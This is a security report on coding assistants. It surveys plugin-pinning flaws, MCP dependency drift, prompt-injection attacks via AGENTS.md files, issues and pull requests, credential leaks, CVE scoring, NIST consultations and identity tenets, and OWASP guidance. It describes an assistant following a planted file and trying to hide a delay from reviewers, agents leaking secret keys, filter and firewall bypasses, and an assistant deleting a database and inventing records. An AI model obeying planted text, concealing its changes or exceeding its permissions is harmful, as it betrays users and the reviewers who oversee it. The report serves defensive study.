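Plugin marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed commit. In September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of Air Security disclosed a flaw in this mechanism, which they named Plugin4Shell. According to Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the assistant would still report a normal installation. The fix is one line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

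An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository and a hosting service that allows branches with misleading names. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), GitHub forbids such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow them. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the hostile code can arrive without any action by the victim the next time the marketplace moves the pin.

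Air Security told all four makers in June 2026. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared the researchers' account with the makers' public pages in late September:

| Product | Response | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June | The release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The changelog names the new check |
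| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry found |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product | Google moved consumer users to its newer Antigravity CLI in June |

As of September 18, nobody had assigned a CVE number and none of the four makers had published an advisory. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub said its platform blocks the misleading names. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Both statements can be true. If they are, the remaining risk falls mainly on companies that run their own code-hosting servers.

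Air built working exploits for all four products, but Help Net Security reports no attacks on real users. In separate research, Air found 925 skills that someone had taken over from their original maintainers, which suggests that an attacker could realistically gain the control of a repository that the exploits require. Air has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a plugin marketplace, and it says its customers were unaffected.

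Pinning a program to one version can also leave its dependencies unpinned. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network-security company, found this problem with an MCP server in Corelight's lab. The server was pinned to one release, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library. The program that launched the server kept the server's own version fixed but fetched its dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the environment.

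Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that the recommended installation of 23 would also pull packages from a public registry, in some cases at every launch. It then installed five servers once, from a list with a fixed hash for each package, and started them directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages stayed the same. But when Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, some of them relevant to security, were already out of date. Someone therefore has to keep reviewing the list, which a rule that only requires pinning would not cover.

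### Instructions planted in a project

*Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, describes a simulated project in which a malicious code library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md, a file the assistant trusts. The developer had asked only for a different greeting, but Codex followed the planted file, added a five-minute delay to the program and tried to keep the delay out of the summary that reviewers would read. The attack did not need internet access, which the team had switched off for the assistant.

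OpenAI acknowledged the report and concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This argument is strong for the delay, because a malicious library could slow the program down by itself. It is weaker for other changes, because the assistant can alter code that never uses the library, and those alterations remain after someone removes the library.

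NVIDIA recommends pinning exact versions of dependencies, protecting AGENTS.md from changes and watching for unexpected edits. Its sandboxing guidance already requires blocking writes to configuration files. Such a block would have stopped this attack only if it also applied to programs that the project runs, because the library, not Codex, wrote AGENTS.md.

A hostile repository need not contain any malicious code, so a reviewer or scanner that examines only the repository can miss the attack. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network. The repository had ordinary setup instructions and a package that failed on first use, then displayed a command to fix the problem. An assistant such as Claude Code would run the command, which fetched the attacker's program from outside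 the repository and gave the attacker control of the machine.

0DIN recommends that assistants show what a command will actually run. This would help with simple scripts, but a program can still select what to download after it starts. The attacker's program arrived through a domain-name lookup, and limiting web addresses alone may not block such lookups.

### Connected services

Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service for hosting code and running builds, and its official MCP server lets an assistant use the service with the developer's permissions. Microsoft had already applied spotlighting, which marks outside text as data, to some of the server's tools. In July 2026, the company Manifold Security found that the tool for fetching pull requests lacked this protection. Text that the website hid from human reviewers reached the model intact (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets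 Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review*, 2026).

In Manifold's test, a reviewer asked an assistant to examine a pull request. The assistant started a process in a different project, read a confidential page that the attacker could not open, and posted its contents where the attacker could read them. It had permission for each step. The attack worked with Copilot CLI and Claude Code, but it required a reviewer with wider access than the attacker and an assistant that used its tools without asking.

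Adding spotlighting to the tool that lacks it would be easy, but it would only make the attack less likely to work. Credentials limited to the project under review would have kept the confidential page out of reach whatever the model did. As of July 21, Microsoft had not released a fix, and no public report described anyone using the technique outside Manifold's tests.

The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes a case much closer to the bug-fixing example. When a developer opened an online workspace from an issue, GitHub automatically gave the issue's text to Copilot as a prompt. Orca Security showed that hidden instructions in the issue could make Copilot leak a token with rights over the repository. The harness treated a stranger's text as a user's request, which is the kind of error a provenance record should expose. Microsoft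 has patched the flaw.

Some assistants start automatically whenever someone opens an issue or pull request, so an attacker does not have to wait for a developer. Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University attacked three assistants that run on GitHub. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's and Google's assistants posted secret keys in public comments after reading hostile text. The third assistant, Copilot, required a developer to assign it the issue first.

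GitHub had protected Copilot with a filter on secret environment variables, a scanner for leaked secrets and a network firewall. Guan got past all three and extracted the stolen credentials through an ordinary upload to GitHub, which the firewall allowed. Restricting each secret to the jobs that need it would be a better defence, and GitHub's security roadmap lists this as a planned measure.

### Attacks with known victims

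*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) gives the clearest account of a victim, summarising a report by the security company Mandiant. An attacker took over an active coding-assistant session at a software provider, and the assistant recommended a malicious package. The package stole access tokens and source code, and the attacker then released a worm that spread to about 100 internal repositories. Trent does not explain how the attacker took over the session, so it is unclear whether hostile text in an issue or web page was responsible.

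Another campaign began in October 2025. Makari's *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys* describes at least 15 plugins for JetBrains code editors that posed as AI coding assistants. They worked as advertised but also sent users' AI service keys to the attacker.

| Incident | Reported harm | Did hostile text steer an assistant? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software provider, reported September 2026 | Stolen tokens and code; a worm in about 100 repositories | Unclear | Trent |
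| ClawHavoc skills | Skills told agents to install software that steals passwords and keys | Yes | Trent |
| JetBrains plugins | Stolen AI service keys; close to 70,000 installations | No, the plugins' own code took the keys | Makari |
| LiteLLM package, March 2026 | Malicious version online for three hours; nearly 47,000 downloads | No, the attacker stole a publishing token | Help Net Security |
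| postmark-mcp server | Data sent out after fifteen clean versions | No, the server's own code did it | Help Net Security |
| Replit, 2025 | Deleted production database and invented records | No, there was no attacker | Help Net Security |

Download and installation counts can overstate the number of victims, because automated systems download packages repeatedly and some users may have installed a JetBrains plugin without ever entering a key it could steal. JetBrains disabled the 15 plugins remotely and told users to remove unverified assistants. It also explained that its verified-vendor badge confirms that a publisher's profile is authentic. The badge is not evidence of what the publisher's code does.

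Most of the known harm in the table came from malicious packages, plugins and servers, so a company with a limited budget has good reason to start by controlling what its assistants can install. But indirect prompt injection may be under-reported. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the assistant used its normal tools and the reviewer's own access, so such a theft would look like ordinary work unless someone examined the sequence of tool calls.

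Replit's assistant deleted a database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. According to Help Net Security, OWASP concluded that such accidents and prompt injection arise from the same weakness in permissions. Accidents are therefore worth recording alongside attacks, since a limit on permissions that prevents one will often prevent the other.

### Faults that the controlled tests missed

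Tests that place hostile text in front of a model could not have found Plugin4Shell, because the faulty code was in the installer and the model played no part in the attack. A product could resist every injection in a benchmark and still install an attacker's plugin. Testers also need to examine installation, updates and how the product connects to outside services.

Even a test of the right component may cover too few paths. Someone testing the Azure DevOps server through its wiki tool would have found spotlighting in place and might reasonably have assumed that the pull-request tool had it too. Manifold read the source code and found that it did not. When a server has many tools, reviewing the source or automatically checking every tool is more likely to reveal a single omission than trying a handful of realistic attacks.

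Given Corelight's results, two laboratories could test the same release of an MCP server with the same settings and unknowingly run different software. A test report should therefore list every installed package and its hash.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Makers sometimes argue that a developer who marks a folder as trusted accepts the risk from its contents. This argument has a reasonable basis, because anyone who builds a project runs its code, with or without an assistant. A CVE normally identifies particular versions that an update can repair, but no update can make a current model immune to hostile text. If every successful injection received a CVE number, the list would soon contain thousands of entries with no fixed version.

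Critics can reply that the developer often has no way to know what they are accepting. In 0DIN's demonstration, even a careful reader of the repository would not have found the attacker's program. Microsoft called the Azure DevOps attack "a known class of AI risk" and advised customers to review changes before asking an AI tool to act on them, but the hostile text did not appear on the page a reviewer would read. The developer's trust also cannot excuse anything that happens before the developer gives it. In the three Claude Code flaws, the product processed a project's files before asking whether the developer trusted them.

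OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant, has a narrow threat model, meaning the set of attacks it is designed to withstand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that Pillar Security found that a malicious MCP server could run code on a Windows machine while the developer was logging in to the server. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, said that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. It still released a fix in September 2026, but without a CVE or an advisory, so scanners that rely on those records would not warn companies running the old version.

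One practical test for a vulnerability is whether the product broke a limit that its maker claims to enforce. Copilot's part in Plugin4Shell qualifies, because GitHub's documentation says that later changes to a repository's branches do not affect pinned plugins. OpenCode's flaw should also qualify, because connecting to a server does not mean allowing it to run programs on the machine. NVIDIA's AGENTS.md attack probably does not qualify, because Codex is supposed to follow that file.

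However, this test rewards makers who promise very little. Cursor could have pointed to its "best-effort" wording and denied that the allowlist had failed. A standard would have to set a minimum list of limits, so that what counts as a failure does not depend on each maker's documentation.

Severity scores vary even when everyone accepts that a flaw exists. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10. For the Cursor flaw, NVD lists GitHub's score of 7.2, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) gives 9.2. Both scores are based on the same description of the flaw, but GitHub's is lower because nobody had reported an exploit. The discoverer's account now includes working examples, so that reduction looks out of date.

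CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708*, from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, gives the same flaw a score of 9.8. It uses an older version of the scale and rates the attack as easy, whereas GitHub rates it as complex. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* adds an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no exploitation but rated the technical impact as total. A company that prioritizes flaws scoring 9 or above might or might not treat this one as urgent, depending on which database it used.

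Makers also judge similar attacks differently. Anthropic rated the severity of Guan's finding about its assistant 9.4, and Google paid a $1,337 bounty. GitHub first called the Copilot attack a known architectural limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500. All three attacks let a stranger steal credentials by writing text on GitHub, though they were not identical.

Such judgements affect how quickly users install a fix. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 gave administrators no reason to install it quickly. Anthropic may have had a good reason to stay silent in June, since the other three products were still vulnerable and details could have helped attackers. That reason largely disappeared when Air published its findings in September.

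### What advisory counts measure

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, version 2.01, tracks 53 projects that build or run AI agents. Help Net Security reports that 28 of them are coding agents. That figure describes the projects in OWASP's survey and should not be read as coding agents' share of all vulnerabilities. The five projects with the most security advisories were:

| Project | Type | Advisories |
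|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding assistant | 22 |
| AutoGPT | Agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Platform for building AI applications | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding assistant | 11 |

Two of the five are coding assistants, and they account for 33 of the 118 advisories. Claude Code has twice as many as Roo-Code, but this does not show that it is less secure. Popular products attract more researchers, and some makers pay for reports. A maker that publishes an advisory for every flaw will also have a higher count than one that fixes flaws without publishing one. OpenCode's September fix did not add to its count, and by September 18 none of the makers of the four products had published an advisory for Plugin4Shell.

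Definitions can affect reported figures even more than disclosure policy does. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which about 13.4% of skills had at least one critical security issue. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or roughly 0.16%. Snyk's figure is more than 80 times higher, but it includes careless mistakes such as exposed secrets, while the later one counts only confirmed malice, so the two are not comparable as rates of malicious skills.

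Counts also go out of date quickly. Seven of the projects in OWASP's survey release updates at least daily, so an old advisory may concern a version that few people still run. How quickly a maker fixes a reported flaw is often more informative. Plugin4Shell makes for an unusually fair comparison of makers, because all four heard about the same kind of mistake in the same month. Anthropic had a fix within that month, and OpenAI had one by August 12, when Air verified it. Microsoft had none when Air published in September.

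## Consultation and guidance in the United States

A public consultation can reach the people who have to pay for security fixes or decide whether every other company should make the same change. Researchers who report vulnerabilities rarely have to do either. In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents, a class of systems that includes coding assistants. A month later, it opened a second consultation on how agents should identify themselves to other systems.

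### What NIST asked

CAISI, the part of NIST that ran the 2025 hijacking tests, issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January and accepted comments until 9 March. The request covered only agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent, which includes an assistant that edits files but not a chatbot that only answers questions. It also excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

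NIST wanted to hear about risks that come from having a model inside the software, and it described three kinds:

- Hostile data reaches the model during training or use. Indirect prompt injection belongs here, and so does the malicious issue in the bug-fixing example.
- Someone has deliberately built a backdoor into the model.
- A model that nobody has tampered with causes harm anyway, for instance by pursuing its goal in a way its operator did not intend.

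The questions fell into five groups:

| Topic | Examples of what NIST asked |
|---|---|
| Threats | Which threats are unique to agents, and how they vary with the model, the harness and the tools |
| Security practices | Which controls help, how mature they are, and how to patch an agent |
| Assessment | How to assess a particular agent, and what model developers should tell the companies that build on their models |
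| Deployment environment | How to limit an agent's access, monitor it and undo its actions |
| Other | Where government help and further research would do most good |

NIST also named nine questions for commenters with little time. Most of them suit coding assistants, since they cover controls, assessment and limits on access. But the short list left out the questions about patching, about documentation from model developers, and about how agents deal with people who are not their users, such as a stranger who writes an issue that the assistant reads. There may therefore be less evidence on those subjects, which is unfortunate because coding assistants change often.

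### What the commenters said

In May 2026, NIST published its summary of the comments as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The report found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats, that concern about those threats is holding back adoption, and that basic security principles still apply but need adapting.

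One principle that needs adapting is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. An administrator can work out that access in advance for a conventional program, but a coding assistant may not know which files it has to change until it has read the bug report. By then, a stranger's text is already in its context.

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, reports that commenters agreed that indirect prompt injection was the most important threat and considered defences inside the model insufficient. The consulting firm BCG told NIST that the security question had shifted from what a model can generate to what a system has permission to execute. Both points fit the results of the controlled tests with adaptive attacks.

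Commenters proposed familiar controls. TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, recommended layered protection. Developers would train models to refuse high-risk actions and test them against known attacks, and the software around the model would enforce strict tool permissions. Anthropic described controls from its own products, including plan approval, configurable tool permissions and models that pause before high-impact actions.

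Most requests to government were for practical help. Riggs and colleagues list implementation guidance, support for information sharing and promotion of standards. According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry groups asked NIST to publish reference implementations, which are working examples that other organisations can copy, and to show how any new guidance relates to existing NIST publications. In the Technology Policy Institute's reading, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a separate one for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and the research centre CSET took this view.

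Commenters differed on how specific the guidance should be. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making them meaningfully more secure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, asked for more measurement. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls for repeatable ways to measure resistance to prompt injection, and for adversarial tests in highly realistic environments.

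These two positions are compatible as long as the guidance stays general. But a repeatable test needs fixed settings, and the chosen settings will make some companies' products look bad. The disagreement is likely to grow when NIST proposes a test.

### How far to trust the comments

Respondents chose to comment, so "wide agreement" describes the commenters, not the industry. Large companies and trade groups have staff to write such comments. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects usually don't, though attackers might use their issue trackers. A trade group's members may also send their own comments, so a count of comments can include the same view several times.

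The wording of the questions probably affected the answers too. NIST asked which threats were unique to agents and how much those threats were creating barriers to adoption. It had already warned in its background text that security problems could stifle adoption, so it is not very surprising that commenters described new threats and barriers to adoption.

NIST also announced that it would post every relevant comment online without redaction, and told commenters to leave out anything confidential. Outsiders can therefore check NIST's summary against the originals. However, a company whose key was stolen through a malicious issue would have a good reason not to mention it, so the consultation is unlikely to reveal many unreported incidents.

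Commercial interests are easier to allow for because most are obvious. Anthropic sells a product with the controls it described, and CCIA's members would bear much of the cost of strict rules. A comment deserves more weight when it goes against the commenter's interest. The Frontier Model Forum's request for more research on prompt injection is an example, since developers gain little by telling customers they have not solved the problem.

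If banks and AI developers both ask for the same kind of guidance, NIST has good reason to think organisations would use it. But the number of commenters who recommend a control is not evidence that the control works.

### Control overlays

Before the consultation began, NIST had started work on extending SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which many organisations already use. In August 2025 it released a concept paper for a set of AI control overlays. A control overlay tailors the catalogue to one type of system. The announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, control enhancements and supplementary guidance.

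NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay authors can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples of each step for coding assistants, because NIST has not published an overlay for them.

| Step | Possible use for a coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Select a control | Include the existing control that blocks network traffic by default and allows exceptions |
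| Modify a control | Extend the protection of configuration settings to instruction files such as AGENTS.md |
| Add guidance | Explain that an approved website may let an attacker receive data through a separate account |
| Set a value | Require the assistant's credentials to expire when the task ends |

With the overlay, an auditor who already checks a company against SP 800-53 could check its coding assistants in the same way, so the company would not need a separate programme for them. The overlay would also turn broad advice such as "limit network access" into something an assessor can verify.

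The main difficulty is that a company using an assistant controls only part of it. The company can restrict the assistant's network access and credentials, but only the maker can change how the harness labels outside text before passing it to the model. NIST plans a separate overlay for AI developers, which draws on existing guidance about protecting training data, model weights and similar items. If that overlay deals only with the model and the others deal only with deployment, no overlay would cover the harness. NIST could avoid this by stating for each control whether the maker or the company using the assistant must implement it.

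NIST has proposed overlays for five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. It describes an agent as a system that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. A coding assistant fits this description and would normally come under the single-agent overlay. But many assistants can hand parts of a job to helper agents, so a product could move into the multi-agent category partway through a task. The two overlays would need to be consistent on basic matters such as protecting secrets.

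As of 2 December 2026, more than fifteen months after the concept paper, the project's page still had no overlay for single agents. The only overlay text it offered was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, which includes systems that screen job applications or estimate credit risk. Such systems can be attacked, but they don't normally read a stranger's bug report and then run commands.

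IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* quotes David Soto, security chief at the cybersecurity company Trellix, who called the government's efforts on agents "barely starting". Soto wants agencies to explain what existing policies mean when an agent does the work, which is almost exactly what a single-agent overlay would do.

### The change from "AI" to "super intelligence"

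The overlays may appear under two names. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". NIST's overlay project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), accordingly became *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) on 20 October. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

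*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an "SI agent" in much the same way as NIST defined an AI agent in January. An ordinary coding assistant fits both definitions, so the new term does not limit a document to systems more capable than today's. NIST has not altered the overlay project's earlier documents, so a complete search needs both sets of terms.

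### The identity project

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), another part of NIST, demonstrates how organisations can apply security standards using products they can already buy. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed an NCCoE project on how to identify agents and control what they may do. Comments were due by 2 April.

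*Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarises the proposal. The project would consider existing standards such as MCP and OAuth, which lets one program use another service with limited rights. It would also look at recording where prompts and data came from to inform decisions about an agent's actions. For coding assistants, this record may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because a harness that checks only the assistant's identity cannot distinguish a request that began with the developer from one that began with a stranger.

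About 650 responses arrived, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, described a split between a larger group that preferred to develop existing standards and a smaller one that preferred to replace them. Galluzzo also said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins this kind of work.

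In August, NIST published a blog post describing bad habits it had seen with AI agents. One of them, according to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* on the Japanese technology site @IT, is running an agent on a local machine with all the rights of the user's account. Many developers run coding assistants this way. The agent can then do almost anything in the developer's name, and the company has trouble keeping a central record of which agent did what. NIST expects people to keep running agents locally, so it recommends strict sandboxes to limit what the agents can reach.

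The post also warns against relying too heavily on human approval. NIST compares repeated approval requests to the login prompts that people learn to accept without reading. It mentions a "flight plan" as one alternative, in which someone approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it goes outside that range. In the bug-fixing example, the plan could let the assistant edit the source code and run the test suite, but not contact new servers. CapScope similarly fixes the assistant's permissions before it reads the issue.

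### The ten design tenets

NIST published ten tenets for agent identity on 27 October 2026 in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), by Harold Booth, two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* groups the tenets' main ideas. The table shows how these ideas apply to the bug-fixing example.

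| What the tenets ask for | In the bug-fixing example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it | The code-hosting site records that the assistant acted for this developer | The record does not show that a stranger's text prompted the action |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The assistant receives access to one repository until the repair is finished | The assistant can still damage that repository |
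| People become involved when the stakes rise | The developer approves any use of the secret key outside the tests | The developer may approve without reading |
| What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | Conventional software checks each request against fixed rules, so nothing in the issue can grant new rights | The rules may allow a harmful action |
| The agent cannot alter the record of its actions | Investigators can trust the log even if the issue told the assistant to hide what it did | The key may be gone before anyone reads the log |

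The fourth row is based on the difference between instructions and enforced limits. NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and under its tenets the access system would make the same decision each time, regardless of what the model has read.

NIST also considers how the tenets work together to prevent a confused deputy attack, which takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate rules and predictable access decisions. Unlike Hardy's compiler, an assistant with delegated authority presents both its own identity and the developer's, so the service can consider both.

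Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of the company KloudStax, explains one way to do this in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent working for one person should be able to do only what both of them have permission to do:

rights in the session = rights of the assistant ∩ rights of the developer

The symbol ∩ means that only the rights on both lists remain. Suppose the developer can change twelve repositories and read the company's billing records, and the assistant may change one of those repositories. In the session, the assistant can change that repository and do nothing else. If it had used the developer's login, it could have changed all twelve and read the billing records too. A rule like this would also have limited the Azure DevOps attack, which relied on the reviewer's wider access.

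However, the formula omits the stranger's rights. Adding them to the intersection would apply David C's rule strictly, but the assistant could then no longer repair the code. The tenets therefore leave a gap that identity alone cannot close, because an assistant that follows instructions in a malicious issue still has a valid identity and a genuine delegation from the developer, and every action it takes may be within its rights.

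Biometric Update describes prompt injection, in this context, as untrusted input that tricks an agent into expanding its own access. But many attacks need only the access the agent already has. For example, an agent may not need any new permissions to leak the key through a public pull request. A complete design would need the identity tenets, a record of where each input came from, and rules that use both.

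Thakker similarly argues that a proxy holding credentials for an agent becomes a confused deputy itself if it adds them to any request the agent makes. In the example, the proxy should add the key only to requests for the cloud service that the tests use, and the key should allow only what the tests need. Thakker would also separate the right to propose a change to infrastructure from the right to apply it. Applied to code, this would let the assistant open a pull request but not merge it, so that someone could first look for a weakened security check.

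NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. A buyer who demanded full compliance today might find no suitable product, but could reasonably ask a vendor which tenets its assistant meets. The NCCoE plans to test the ideas in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example designs and build instructions. The guide will probably not appear soon, since NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still describes a draft project description as a future step.

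### Which incidents count

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

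"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source told the agent to take the action. A footnote explains that actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, and so are not the primary cause of a control incident. Under this definition, two very similar events in the bug-fixing example belong in different categories:

- The assistant cannot get a test to pass, searches the machine for other credentials and uses one it finds. This is a control incident if it breaks the operator's limits and is serious enough.
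- The assistant does the same because the stranger's issue told it to. This is not a control incident, although it may well be a cybersecurity incident.

The agencies sensibly distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem. The two can overlap, since an agent acting on its own may break into someone else's system. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the key question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The answer affects the repair, because developers may need to change how they train a model that evades its limits without any prompting, while a successful injection calls for better separation from hostile text and a search for the attacker. Existing incident procedures cover attacks by outsiders.

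Critics think the definition leaves out too much. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects to the exclusion of prompt injection and the lack of monitoring of the identities that agents use. Parnes is the co-founder of a security company and may benefit from broader requirements. But the objection has some force for coding assistants, because hostile text is one of the main reasons they act against their users.

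The definition is also hard to apply early in an investigation. Someone who discovers that a key was stolen may not know for days whether hostile text was involved, and the text may have been deleted by then. The published summary of the Mandiant case still does not settle that question. A company that waited to classify such an incident before responding would lose time.

Some cases are mixed. A malicious issue might contain only an instruction to download a file, and the assistant might then disable a security check on its own initiative to make the download work. The footnote's phrase "primary cause" leaves room for judgement in such cases, so two companies could easily report the same event differently.

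The scope could affect organisations beyond those the agencies had in mind. The National Law Review's analysis predicts that the definition will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If a contract for a coding assistant requires the vendor to report only "control incidents", the customer might never hear about a successful prompt injection. Customers should therefore ask for reports of both. A single reporting form could record whether the harmful action came from the operator's instructions, an attacker's instructions, the agent alone or an unknown cause, and investigators could correct the entry as they learn more.

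## Requirements from security communities and protocol projects

NIST has not yet published its overlay for single agents, but security communities and companies have written documents that apply to coding assistants. The most specific is OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, which names Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and several other products. The others cover AI agents or AI systems in general, or one part of an assistant, such as its skills.

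### Risks, advice and requirements

The table shows which of the main documents list risks, which give advice and which state requirements that an outsider can check.

| Document | Version and date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet | Web page with no version number or date | Advice, as lists of what to do and what to avoid |
| OWASP, Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 2026 edition, December 2025 | Risks |
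| OWASP, AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) | Version 1.0, the latest stable release | 191 checkable requirements |
| OWASP, Agentic Skills Top 10 | Version 1.0, August 2026; an incubator project, OWASP's label for early work | Risks, with suggested mitigations |
| Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions | September 2025 | Advice on how to word instructions to an assistant |

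Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* says that OWASP built its list of agentic risks from real incidents in 2025, including the compromise of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installations. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* names several entries, three of which fit the bug-fixing example well. A hostile issue that redirects the assistant is "Agent Goal Hijack". If the assistant saves the stranger's text in AGENTS.md, that is "Memory & Context Poisoning". If a developer approves a harmful command because the assistant proposed it, that is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". These names help people discuss an attack, but a list of risks is not a test that a product can pass or fail.

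AISVS is the only one of the five written for assessors. OWASP sorts its requirements into three levels, from basic controls to defences against sophisticated attackers. A companion wiki lists suggested audit steps and evidence for each requirement. OWASP also locks the text of each release, so all assessors who use version 1.0 work from the same text.

Citations of these requirements need to include the version, because the numbering changes. In a draft of the chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requirement 9.4.3 covers logs that reveal tampering, but in version 1.0, C9.4.3 covers the rotation of agents' credentials.

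The version of the skills list is harder to establish. OWASP labels one copy version 0.5, but an OWASP project page (2026) has a version 1.0 badge and gives March 2026 as its last update. *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, from the security company Mend, dates version 1.0 to 17 August. A customer who cites the list in a contract should attach a copy.

### Provenance, permissions and testing

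On provenance, OWASP's cheat sheet tells developers to treat "all repository content (issues, PRs, comments, READMEs) as untrusted input", and to treat one agent's output the same way when another agent receives it. This is sound advice, but it does not explain how a harness should keep track of untrusted text after the model has summarised it.

The draft AISVS chapter requires logs to record who started the task, which policy applied, what parameters the tool received and who approved the action. It does not require them to identify the text that prompted the action. If an issue posted by a stranger led a developer's assistant to send out a secret key, a compliant log might record that the assistant sent the key but not that the issue prompted it.

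The documents are stronger on permissions. The agentic Top 10 includes a principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, describes as giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. This goes further than least privilege, which in the bug-fixing example might give the assistant access to one repository. Applying least agency would also mean deciding whether the assistant should be able to open a public pull request there without anyone's approval.

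OWASP's advice on secrets is inconsistent for coding assistants. The cheat sheet tells developers to keep secrets in "environment variables, vault services, or encrypted secret stores" and never in project files. But the key in the bug-fixing example is already in the environment, where the assistant can print it with one command. The draft AISVS chapter is better because it requires credentials to stay out of everything the model can observe, for instance by having a proxy add them to requests.

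The testing requirements are the weakest. The cheat sheet recommends measuring confidence by "adversarial testing results and independent analysis", but that advice appears in a section on tests that assistants write for their own code. The draft AISVS chapter on agents calls for security testing of runaway loops, exhausted budgets and partial failures. It does not specify how capable an attacker should be or how many attempts the attacker should get, though AISVS has a separate chapter on adversarial robustness.

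### Instructions for writing safer code

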